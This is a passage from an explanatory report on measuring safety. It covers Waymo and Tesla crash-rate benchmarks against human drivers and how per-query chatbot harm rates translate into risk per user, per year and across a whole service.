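| No Autopilot, safety features off | 102.2 | merged |
| No Autopilot, all cars | not given | 101.6 |

Before the revision, readers could see that Autopilot's crash rate was 51% lower than that of cars with their safety features on. Afterwards, the only comparison available for the same quarter showed a difference of 79%.

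The merged rate is strange because it is almost the same as the old rate for cars with safety features off, and few people drive that way. Teslas turn on emergency braking by default at the start of each drive. Researchers checked 659 cars of various makes with front crash prevention and found it on in 93% of them. The merged rate for the first quarter of 2020 could be right only if Teslas covered about six times as many miles with the features off as with them on. Goodall considered whether Tesla had sorted its crashes unusually or left some out, but concluded that nobody can tell without more information from the company.

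Miles per crash is also an awkward unit because equal increases in it don't prevent equal numbers of crashes. Going from 1 to 2 million miles per crash prevents 50 crashes in every 100 million miles, while going from 4 to 5 million prevents only 5. For this reason, the RAVE checklist, a set of guidelines for such studies, recommends crashes per mile over miles per crash.

### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

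Waymo reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. That is about 183 crashes, 82% fewer than the 1,024 expected at the benchmark rate.

| City | Waymo miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
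|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's own rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold. Most of the difference between a 65% reduction and a 90% one therefore comes from the benchmark. The overall benchmark is an average of the city benchmarks, weighted by Waymo's mileage in each city. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected at the benchmark rates.

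Waymo first chooses types of harm that appear in both sets of records. NHTSA's Standing General Order has required operators of automated cars to report even very minor contacts, most of which a human driver would never report to the police. Waymo therefore focuses on injuries and airbag deployments. It counts a crash if anyone involved was hurt, inside or outside its car, regardless of fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle or its vehicle was in a parking space, because police data don't count such vehicles either.

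Next it counts the vehicles in human crashes instead of the crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100. A Waymo that drives 100 miles and then hits somebody else's car has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as bad if compared with the figure of one in 200.

The crash and mileage data for human drivers come from state records for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles, and it excludes freeway driving because its taxis have driven few miles on freeways.

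Waymo then corrects the benchmark for unreported injury crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the reported rate by 0.68, which raises the overall benchmark from about 2.56 to 3.77. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that the 32% is a national estimate and that reporting may differ between cities. It doesn't make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

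The last step weights the benchmark by where Waymo drives, using a method from *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024). Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their overall rate is 2.8. If a taxi company does 70% of its driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. A rate of 1.5 for its taxis would be 46% below 2.8 but 69% below 4.8. Waymo does the same calculation with small map cells in place of the centre and suburbs.

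Crash rates are higher late at night, but the benchmark can't yet account for the hour of the day because the public mileage data are yearly averages. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used a new source of mileage data to build benchmarks for human drivers at different hours and on different days.

### Three crashes against 58

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that seriously injure or kill somebody than the benchmark predicts. Its city figures imply that this compares three crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco, with a predicted total of about 58.

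The gap is too wide for chance to explain, even with only three crashes. If we treat the benchmark as exact, a 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. A fourth crash would have lowered the estimate from 95% to 93%. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time, so the count could rise. With three more crashes, the reduction would still be about 90%.

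The three crashes are too few to support separate claims about individual cities or deaths. Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta each show a 100% reduction, but the benchmark predicts only about two serious crashes for Atlanta, and a company whose cars crashed at the average human rate would have a fair chance of having none there. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

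### San Francisco: 35% or 90%

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body independent of Waymo, published its own comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers from 2021 to 2024.

To account for unreported crashes, they removed minor crashes from the automated total, whereas Waymo added missing crashes to the human total. They read the reports on 736 crashes of automated cars from several companies and asked of each whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. They answered yes or maybe for 22%, and to be cautious they counted every "maybe" as a yes. That left 64 crashes of driverless Waymos in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. These judgements are subjective, which they call perhaps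 the study's main limitation.

The two studies agree fairly well overall but differ sharply on San Francisco.

| City | IIHS, all police-reportable crashes | IIHS, injury crashes | Waymo, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 82% lower | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 78% lower | 65% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 76% lower | 90% lower |

Austin came out 3% higher in the IIHS study, but on only two Waymo crashes.

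Part of the gap comes from which crashes count as harm. In the IIHS data, counting only injury crashes raises the reduction in San Francisco from 35% to 76%. The 76% is based on five Waymo crashes, so it is statistically compatible with Waymo's figure of 90%.

Teoh and colleagues do not say why the figure for all crashes is so low. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that it might reflect inconsistencies in what people report to the police. The study's counts are consistent with this. In the San Francisco area, 53% of the human crash involvements in police records included an injury, compared with 44% in Los Angeles and 29% in Phoenix. If people in the San Francisco area report fewer minor collisions, police records would understate the human rate for all crashes, and therefore Waymo's advantage. But crashes there could also be more harmful, for example because more people walk, and nobody has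 tested either explanation.

The two studies also compare the taxis with different human drivers. IIHS used the whole San Francisco urbanised area, including Oakland, although Waymo's taxis stayed roughly within the city of San Francisco at the time. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use. Without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, the human injury rates nearly match in Phoenix (1.33 per million miles in Waymo's study and 1.36 in IIHS's) and Los Angeles (1.69 and 1.75), but in San Francisco they are 4.56 and 1.28.

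No source shows that the area explains the difference, though it is the most obvious possible explanation. The years also differ, since about four-fifths of Waymo's San Francisco miles came after the IIHS study ended. Teoh and colleagues warn that the official mileage for San Francisco changed dramatically in 2024, possibly because of an error.

How the cities are weighted hardly affects the result. IIHS pooled the human drivers of all four cities, weighting each city by the miles those drivers drove. Weighting by Waymo's mileage instead changes the overall reduction only from 68% to 67%.

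Waymo's safety benefit is large whichever area is used for comparison, but its size depends on the choice. Applying Waymo's correction for unreported crashes to the IIHS injury rate for the wider area gives a benchmark of 1.88 instead of 6.71, which lowers Waymo's reduction in San Francisco from 90% to 64%. The local benchmark is better for somebody deciding whether to take a Waymo or drive across the city, because both trips use the same streets. The wider area is easier for outsiders to define and check, which is part of the reason IIHS gives for using it.

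### From a rate per mile to a crash every eight days

In an earlier update, after about 170 million miles, Waymo said that it was preventing roughly one serious-injury crash every eight days. The figures to June 2026 give nearly the same answer:

1. The benchmark predicts 58 serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, and Waymo had 3, so it had 55 fewer.
2. Dividing 271.3 million by 55 gives one fewer crash for every 4.9 million miles.
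3. Waymo put its driving at over 4 million miles a week, or about 570,000 a day.
4. At that pace, 4.9 million miles take 8.6 days, and slightly less if the weekly mileage is a little above 4 million.

How often Waymo prevents a crash depends on how much its cars drive as well as how safe they are. If Waymo doubled its mileage and its cars got no safer, it would prevent a crash about every four days instead of every eight.

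The number of prevented crashes is also more sensitive to the benchmark than the percentage reduction is. If San Francisco's human rate for serious crashes were the same as Phoenix's, 0.10 per million miles instead of 0.39, the benchmark would predict about 33 serious crashes instead of 58. Waymo's reduction would fall only from 95% to 91%, but Waymo would be preventing one serious crash every 16 days instead of every eight or nine. Anyone who uses the number of prevented crashes to weigh costs and benefits should therefore check San Francisco's benchmark carefully.

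The figure depends on what would otherwise have happened, as do the forecasts of lives saved that Vardi criticised. It assumes that average local drivers would have driven all of Waymo's miles, but some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home.

### Objections to the human benchmark

Streetsblog USA objected that the average human driver is far too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. A car that beats that average may still be worse than a careful driver. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating the average doesn't make a car "safe". They consider it legitimate to compare automated cars either with how people actually drive or with how well people could drive. Waymo replies that the average driver is the right benchmark for measuring its cars' effect on current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober or attentive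 people drive.

Waymo has tried to avoid this problem with simulations. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results show how the software handles crashes that people had, but they can't reveal new kinds of crash that only an automated car would cause.

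CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggested that Waymo's numbers might look less impressive beside those of new cars with modern driver assistance. Insurance claims partly address this. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against all local drivers and against drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

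| | Compared with all drivers | Compared with newer cars |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage claims | 88% lower | 86% lower |
| Bodily injury claims | 92% lower | 90% lower |

Newer cars did better than the average, but not by enough to change the conclusion. The result rests on few claims. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, reports nine for property damage and two for bodily injury. With two injury claims, compared with about 20 expected for newer cars, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 99%. Claims also differ from crashes because people claim against the driver they think is liable. If somebody rear-ends a Waymo waiting at a red light, the collision adds to Waymo's crash count but usually not to the claims against it.

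Professional drivers might be a fairer comparison for an automated taxi. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human Uber drivers. Its crash rates ranged from about 14 to 64 per million miles, several times the 4.06 that IIHS found for human drivers, so one can't mix figures from the two studies. Waymo says no public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers cover enough kinds of crash to support a full benchmark.

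#### Empty cars

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could get hurt, but a Waymo on its way to a passenger has nobody. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos that crashed were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that, among crashes serious enough to compare, somebody was hurt in 66% of those involving human drivers and 28% of those involving driverless cars. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raised the second figure to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

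Empty seats don't account for 42% of Waymo's overall advantage, because most of that advantage comes from having fewer crashes. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anybody is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle are also 82% below the benchmark. This is a good reply to the claim that empty seats explain the result.

The comparison also depends on whether the unit of exposure includes empty miles. A passenger may care about the risk per mile they travel, and a taxi has to drive some empty miles to provide those. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, it would have 1.34 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, which is 64% below the human benchmark instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't publish the true share, and human taxi drivers also travel without passengers, so the fair adjustment is unknown.

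Teoh and colleagues add that extra traffic from driverless taxis could cancel some of the benefit. Waymo answers that total driving would have to grow by over 80% before crashes increased, which it considers unrealistic. The crash rates imply an even higher threshold. Waymo's taxis have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers have 3.77, so the taxis would have to drive 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

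#### Harm without a crash

Ahmed Banafa of San José State University says in ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) that crash studies are too narrow because they miss unsafe behaviour that doesn't end in a collision. His example was the Fourth of July in 2026, when dozens of Waymos clogged streets in San Francisco. Waymo's figures include crashes in which somebody runs into one of its stopped cars, but they would not include a blocked ambulance. The crash rates, even if accurate, therefore can't support a claim about all the harm that driverless taxis cause.

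A poorly chosen harm event can also make automated cars look worse than they are. Researchers often treat a tow as a sign of a serious crash. In the federal reports on automated cars, Jang found 791 crashes after which only the automated car was towed, and 159 after which the other vehicle was, mainly because operators collect any car that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage. When Jang counted every tow, automated cars seemed to have ten times the human share of reversing crashes, but no such crashes remained when he counted only tows of the other vehicle.

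#### Other companies and other cities

None of these results covers automated cars in general. Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage data for the IIHS method. The same study found 41 police-reportable crashes by driverless cars from Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless operations in October 2023, but could not calculate a crash rate from them.

Waymo's record also combines miles driven on several years of software versions. Waymo says that dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that it tests each new release separately before using it.

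Insurers have to choose a comparison because they must set a price when Waymo enters a new city. They usually take a weighted average of a city's own record and the record of all cities together, and give the city more weight as its data grow. Jang estimated these weights from 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The weight on each city's own record was only 12% to 46%. A new city has no record of its own, so insurers would have to base its first price entirely on experience elsewhere.

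## How is a rate per query turned into a risk per user or per year?

To turn a rate per query into a risk per user or per year, one needs to know how many queries there are and whether harm in one makes harm in another more likely. In the simplest case, every query has the same probability p of causing a harm event, and the queries are independent, so harm in one has no bearing on the others. The probability of at least one harm event in n queries then follows in three steps:

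1. One query passes without harm with probability 1 − p.
2. Because the queries are independent, these probabilities multiply, so all n queries pass without harm with probability (1 − p)^n.
3. In every other case at least one query causes harm, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The same formula gave the risk of a fatal crash over 40,000 car trips. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is almost exactly e^(−np), where e is about 2.718, so the probability of at least one event is close to 1 − e^(−np).

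Each query contributes p harm events on average, so the expected count over n queries is np. This holds even if the queries aren't independent, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

| Expected count, np | Probability of at least one event |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

People often multiply the number of queries, n, by the rate of harm per query, p, and treat the result as the probability of at least one harm. This is a good approximation when np is small. The result is about 5% too high at np = 0.1, and at np = 1 it is 100% when the true probability is about 63%.

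A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) makes this substitution. It describes a model that receives a million queries a day, each with at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and gives the chance of at least one harmful output as approximately nε = 1, where ε is the paper's symbol for p. But nε is the expected number of harmful outputs. If the chance per query is exactly one in a million, the probability of at least one harmful output in a day is 63%, so 37% of days would pass without one, and 26% would have two or more. The slip doesn't affect the paper's main argument, which concerns models that receive billions of queries a day, because at that volume the probability is almost 1.

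Since the expected count needs only multiplication, it is easy to extend from test results to their consequences. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* estimates a platform's yearly copyright losses by multiplying its number of queries by a chain of further factors:

- the probability that a query is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safety training (about 1%)
- the probability that a jailbreak asks for copyrighted material
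- the probability that the model then fails (about 1%)
- the probability that somebody enforces the copyright
- the resulting loss

A platform with 3.65 million queries a year would receive about 36,500 jailbreaks. If one in ten asked for copyrighted material, the model would fail on about 1% of those 3,650 requests, or about 36 times a year. Each probability has to be conditional on the steps before it, so the failure rate has to come from jailbreaks that ask for copyrighted material, not from ordinary queries. The 1% share of queries that are jailbreaks is uncertain because it comes from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found that WildChat's users resemble the most active users of Microsoft's Copilot more than typical ones.

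If a change in the definition of the harm event changes the rate per query, the expected number of events per user or per year changes in proportion. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counted failures on 90 prompts under three definitions. The narrowest covered only harmful responses. The second added responses in which the model did not refuse, which were 14.14% of responses from Google's Gemma. The widest also added gibberish, which was 6.10% of responses from OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Over a million similar queries, adding non-refusals would add about 141,000 failures for Gemma, and adding gibberish would add about 61,000 for GPT-OSS.

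### A service with 100 million users

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users who each send 10 queries a day, and one query in a million causes harm.

| Exposure | Queries | Expected count | Probability of at least one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user for a day | 10 | 0.00001 | 0.001% |
| One user for a year | 3,650 | 0.00365 | 0.36% |
| The whole service for a minute | 694,000 | 0.69 | 50% |
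| The whole service for a day | 1 billion | 1,000 | Almost 100% |
| The whole service for a year | 365 billion | 365,000 | Almost 100% |

On the larger service, the chance of a day without a harm event is e^(−1,000), which is effectively zero. The service causes 100,000 times as many harm events as the platform with 1,000 users, but each user's yearly risk is the same on both, 1 in 274.

Ten queries a day is more than most people send. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives figures for mid-2025 that work out to about 3.6 messages a day per weekly user. At that rate, the yearly risk would fall to 0.13%.

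One can also run the calculation backwards, from an acceptable risk to the rate that a developer has to achieve. If R is the acceptable probability of at least one event in n queries, then

p = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n)

To keep each user's yearly risk to 1 in 10,000, the chatbot could cause harm in at most one query in 36.5 million. To keep the chance of any harm event in a deployment-year to 1%, the limit is about one query in 36 trillion. A safety target stated only as "a 1% yearly risk" could therefore be far harder to meet if it refers to the whole service than if it refers to a single user.

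### When a few users carry most of the risk

The yearly risk of 0.36% assumes everybody faces the same risk. But a chatbot's mistakes about medicines might mainly endanger people who take several of them. The table keeps the total at 365,000 harm events a year and changes only who bears the risk.

| Users who carry all the risk | Their rate per query | Expected events for each of them | Share of them who come to harm | Share of all users who come to harm |
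|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00365 | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.365 | 31% | 0.31% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 3.65 | 97% | 0.097% |
| 0.01% | 1 in 100 | 36.5 | Almost 100% | 0.01% |

In the bottom row, 10,000 people suffer about 36 harm events each and nobody else suffers any. The share of users who are harmed falls because more of the events happen to the same people. For a given average rate and the same number of queries per person, that share is highest when everyone faces the same risk.

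When risk is concentrated in a few users, the share of users who come to harm also grows more slowly over time. If everybody faces the same risk, that share rises from 0.36% in one year to 3.6% in ten. If 1% of users carry all the risk, it rises from 0.31% to only 0.97%, because by then most of the people at risk have already come to harm. The one-year figures are almost the same, so a researcher can't predict the ten-year figure from the one-year figure alone.

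Users' rates usually vary more smoothly than in these examples. A common way to describe such variation is the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and its average is α/(α + β). If users' rates follow it, the probability that a randomly chosen user meets at least one harm event in n queries is

1 − B(α, β + n) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, which most statistical software can calculate. For rare harms, this is close to 1 − (1 + nm/α)^(−α), where m is the average rate. A large α means that most users have rates near the average, and an α near zero means that a few users carry most of the risk. With an average of one in a million and 3,650 queries, the yearly risk is 0.36% when α is 1, 0.31% when α is 0.01 and 0.15% when α is 0.001.

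Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, apply this model to prompts instead of users. They try each prompt a limited number of times, find the α and β that best fit the successes, and forecast how many prompts would succeed at least once in many more attempts. An operator could do the same with counts of queries and harm events for each user. The method assumes that every attempt on a prompt has the same probability of success, so they exclude attackers who adapt to earlier answers. A user who rewords a dangerous request after each refusal may become more likely to succeed with each attempt, and the formula would then understate the risk.

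Jailbreak experiments show that applying one average rate to every request can give badly wrong predictions. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several models. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to 1.0% of them when it produced its most likely response. If every request had a 1% chance of a harmful answer on each attempt, practically all 313 would have produced at least one harmful answer within 10,000 attempts, but only 27.1% did. The comparison is rough because the 10,000 attempts used random sampling instead of the most likely response, but the gap is far too large for that to matter much.

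Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the pattern in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* using repeated attempts on 159 harmful prompts. Each prompt followed the formula for independent attempts, but the average across prompts approached 100% much more slowly because the prompts least likely to work made up a growing share of those that had not yet worked. Meta's Llama 3 8B was an exception because every prompt worked on it within the permitted number of attempts, so no such group slowed the average.

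Epidemiologists face the same problem with infections. *The Rise and Fall of HIV in High-Prevalence Countries* describes a study of 563 heterosexual partners of people with HIV. Of those with fewer than ten unprotected contacts, 10% caught the virus, compared with only 23% after 2,000 contacts. At a constant risk of 1% per contact, almost everybody would have caught it by then. The article concludes that the first few contacts are more dangerous than later ones. But the same pattern could arise if some people are much more susceptible than others and catch the virus early, and the two percentages alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

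#### Heavy and light users

Users can also differ in exposure. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of a platform hosting thousands of AI models. The average was about 19,400 requests per user in a year, but most users sent relatively few and a small group sent very many.

Suppose that 1% of the invented chatbot's users send 500 queries a day each, making up half of all queries, while the others send about 5 each. Every query still has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm. Each heavy user then faces a yearly risk of 17%, and each of the others 0.18%. The average across all users is 0.35%, close to the original 0.36%, but it is almost twice the typical user's risk and a small fraction of a heavy user's.

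Nixon and colleagues suggest that the heaviest "users" may be automated applications or services that pass on other people's requests. A 17% yearly risk for such an account is a poor guide to any individual's risk, because thousands of people could share the account.

### When many failures share one cause

The same model answers every query, so one flaw can affect all users at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the invented chatbot has a flaw that causes harm once in 10,000 queries, and a 99% chance that it never causes harm. The average rate is still one in a million (1% × 1/10,000), and the expected count is still 365,000 events a year, but the chance of any harm event during the year falls to about 1%. If the flaw exists, it causes about 100,000 events a day, or 36.5 million a year.

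A randomly chosen user has the same risk in both cases. Before anybody knows whether the flaw exists, each user has a 1% × 31% = 0.31% chance of coming to harm within the year, and so does a randomly chosen user when 1% of users carry all the risk. But when 1% of users carry all the risk, about 306,000 people come to harm every year. With the possible flaw, there is a 99% chance that nobody does and a 1% chance that nearly 31 million people do. A regulator or insurer therefore couldn't reasonably treat the two cases alike, although a user could.

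Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give a formula for the probability that at least one of n queries produces a bad output when the queries have different probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

When all the probabilities are small, this is close to 1 − e^(−S), where S is their sum. The chance that the service causes any harm therefore depends almost entirely on that sum, and hardly at all on which queries carry the risk. But because the formula multiplies the terms, it is valid only if the queries fail independently once their probabilities are known. With the possible flaw, entering one in a million for every query would give a near-certainty of harm, although the true chance is 1%. The correct method is to calculate the probability of harm with the flaw and without it, then average the two results, weighted by how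 likely the flaw is.

The 1% risk applies once to each model, not once a year. If the operator can detect harm events, it would notice a flaw that causes 100,000 of them a day almost at once, so a first week with none detected would practically rule out such a flaw. If the company kept the same model for ten years, the chance of any harm would stay at about 1%. If it released a new model every year, each with an independent 1% chance of such a flaw, the chance over ten years would be 9.6%.

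Daily counts can help reveal shared causes of failure. If queries failed independently, the chatbot would cause between about 940 and 1,060 harm events on 95% of days. Much larger swings would suggest that the failures are connected or that the amount or kind of use is changing.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a real fault with a shared cause, which produced poor answers but no documented injury. From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. A later change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. On Google Cloud, it affected less than 0.0004% of requests.

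About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user would have a 30% chance of at least one error after about 44 messages and a 98% chance after 500. But the errors were not independent, because once the wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too. This "sticky" routing concentrates errors among fewer users, who get long runs of bad answers. Nobody outside the company can tell how much it affected the 30% figure without knowing how many messages people sent.

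In an extreme case of stickiness, harm in one of a user's ten daily queries would always mean harm in the other nine. A year would then contain 365 independent chances of harm per user instead of 3,650. At the same average rate, the yearly risk would fall from 0.36% to 0.036%, but each affected user would suffer ten harm events in a day. Such clustering may matter for automated work. Nixon and colleagues found that about half of users' repeat requests to the same model came within 0.1 second of the previous one. Software sends requests that quickly, and many of them probably belong to a single task.

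### When the model, its users or their habits change

The yearly figures so far assume that the rate and the amount of use stay constant. If either changes, one can split the year into periods, multiply each period's number of queries by its rate, and add the results to get the expected count. If the queries are independent, the probability of at least one event is again 1 − e^(−expected count).

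Suppose an update halfway through the year halves the invented chatbot's rate to one in two million, while the number of queries doubles to 2 billion a day. The chatbot still causes 1,000 harm events a day and 365,000 over the year. A simple average of the two rates is 0.75 per million, which would imply about 411,000 events. The correct average is 0.67 per million, because two-thirds of the year's queries came after the update.

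Multiplying one month's harm events by twelve could give a badly wrong figure for the year, because both traffic and the models in use can change during that time. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, daily requests rose through mid-2025, peaked around late summer and autumn, and fell in early 2026. By the end of the year, other models had overtaken those that handled the most traffic at the start.

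If the rate of harm per session is constant, growth in total sessions increases total harm, but it increases the risk per user only if each user has more sessions. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) found that ChatGPT sessions per household in its sample tripled between October 2024 and July 2025. The increase in the number of households using ChatGPT accounted for 65.5% of the growth, heavier use by each household for 14.9%, and the combination of the two for the rest. These shares imply that 2.3 times as many households used ChatGPT, with 1.3 times as many sessions each on average. At a constant rate per session, the total number of harm events would triple, but the expected number per household using ChatGPT would rise by only 30%.

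People may also use a chatbot more as they get used to it. OpenAI's figures, reported in TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026), show users sending about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. If somebody's use rose steadily from 10 queries a day to 15 over six months and then stayed there, their risk in the first year would be 0.50% instead of 0.36%. But the average can also rise because light users drop out, which doesn't raise anybody's risk.

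The average user's behavior often changes because new people join. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 Copilot users during six months of 2024 and compared them with daily samples of all conversations. Across the whole population, people wrote longer sentences and used Copilot for more complex tasks over time. Individual users changed much less, and those who joined later already had different habits when they arrived. Average risk could change in the same way. If 50 million newcomers with a rate of three in a million joined the invented chatbot's 100 million users, the average rate would rise by two-thirds even though the existing users faced the same risk as before.

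People who have bad experiences may also leave. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users of Claude Code had cancelled their subscriptions after its performance declined. In the case where 1% of users carry all the risk, suppose that everybody leaves after their first harm event and nobody joins. The chatbot would cause about 306,000 events in the first year and 212,000 in the second. The model would be just as dangerous to each remaining high-risk user, so the 31% fall would not mean it had become safer. *The Potential Impact of Male Circumcision on HIV in Sub-Saharan Africa* applies similar reasoning to infection. People at greater risk tend to catch HIV earlier, so the average risk falls among those who haven't caught it.

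### Which conversions need data on individual users

An average rate is enough for some conversions, while others depend on how harm is spread among people or over time.

| Figure wanted | Is an average rate enough? | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Expected count for the whole service | Yes | Total number of queries |
| Upper limit on the share of users who come to harm | Yes | Total number of queries and users |
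| Probability that the service causes any harm | Only if queries are independent | Total number of queries; otherwise also the likelihood and effect of shared flaws |
| Share of users who come to harm | No | Each user's queries and rate, or a count of the different people harmed |
| Risk to a particular user | No | That person's queries and the rate for similar people |
| Ten-year risk, given the one-year risk | No | Who carries the risk, and how the model and its use will change |

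The upper limit holds because the number of people harmed can't exceed the number of harm events, provided each event harms one person. With 365,000 events and 100 million users, at most 0.365% of users are harmed in a year, however the risk is spread among them. The limit is useful for reassurance, but the true share could be far smaller.

An operator that can link harm events to users can count how many users were harmed, so it doesn't need a formula to find their share. Comparing that count with the number of events also shows whether some users bear more of the risk than others. If the 73 wrong doses on the platform with 1,000 users had been distributed at random, about 70 different users would have taken them, but only 60 did.

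Such counts depend on identifying people correctly. For Copilot, Hicke and Tomlinson could use account logins and cookies, but for WildChat they had only scrambled internet addresses. Counting by address can merge several people who share a connection, or split one person who connects from both home and work. If every user of the invented chatbot appeared in the records as two people with half the queries each, the apparent yearly risk would fall from 0.36% to 0.18%.

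## What do published rates of chatbot harm count?

The rates that AI companies have published mostly count warning signs in conversations, not injuries or deaths. In the best-known example, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. This is a prevalence with an exposure window of one week. It doesn't measure the share of users who show such signs over a year, or the number of people ChatGPT harmed.

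### OpenAI's weekly figures

The estimate appears in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), along with figures for two other kinds of distress.

| Kind of distress | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
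| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users is larger than the share of messages in every row because someone who shows signs of distress in only a few of a week's messages still counts as a user in distress. United Nations University's figures imply 3.6 messages per user per day. At that rate, 100,000 users send about 2.5 million messages a week, of which 250 (0.01%) show possible signs of psychosis or mania. By OpenAI's other figure, 70 of those users (0.07%) show such signs, so each of them sends three or four such messages a week on average. The same calculation gives five for emotional attachment.

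The calculation doesn't work for suicide because OpenAI defined the risk differently for users and messages. It counted users only if they showed explicit signs of planning or intent, but its message count also included implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The 0.05% of messages therefore probably come from more people than the 0.15% of users.

These units are easy to mix up. heise's *ChatGPT*, an article on a German technology news site, reported that 0.15% of weekly conversations were about suicide and self-harm, and that 0.05% of chats contained concrete suicidal intentions. The percentages were right, but the 0.15% refers to users and the 0.05% to messages, and the stricter definition applies to the 0.15%. The article then multiplied 0.15% by 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million conversations instead of 1.2 million people.

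OpenAI notes that some people show more than one kind of distress, so the three shares of users also shouldn't be added up. Together the three groups make up between 0.15% and 0.37% of weekly users.

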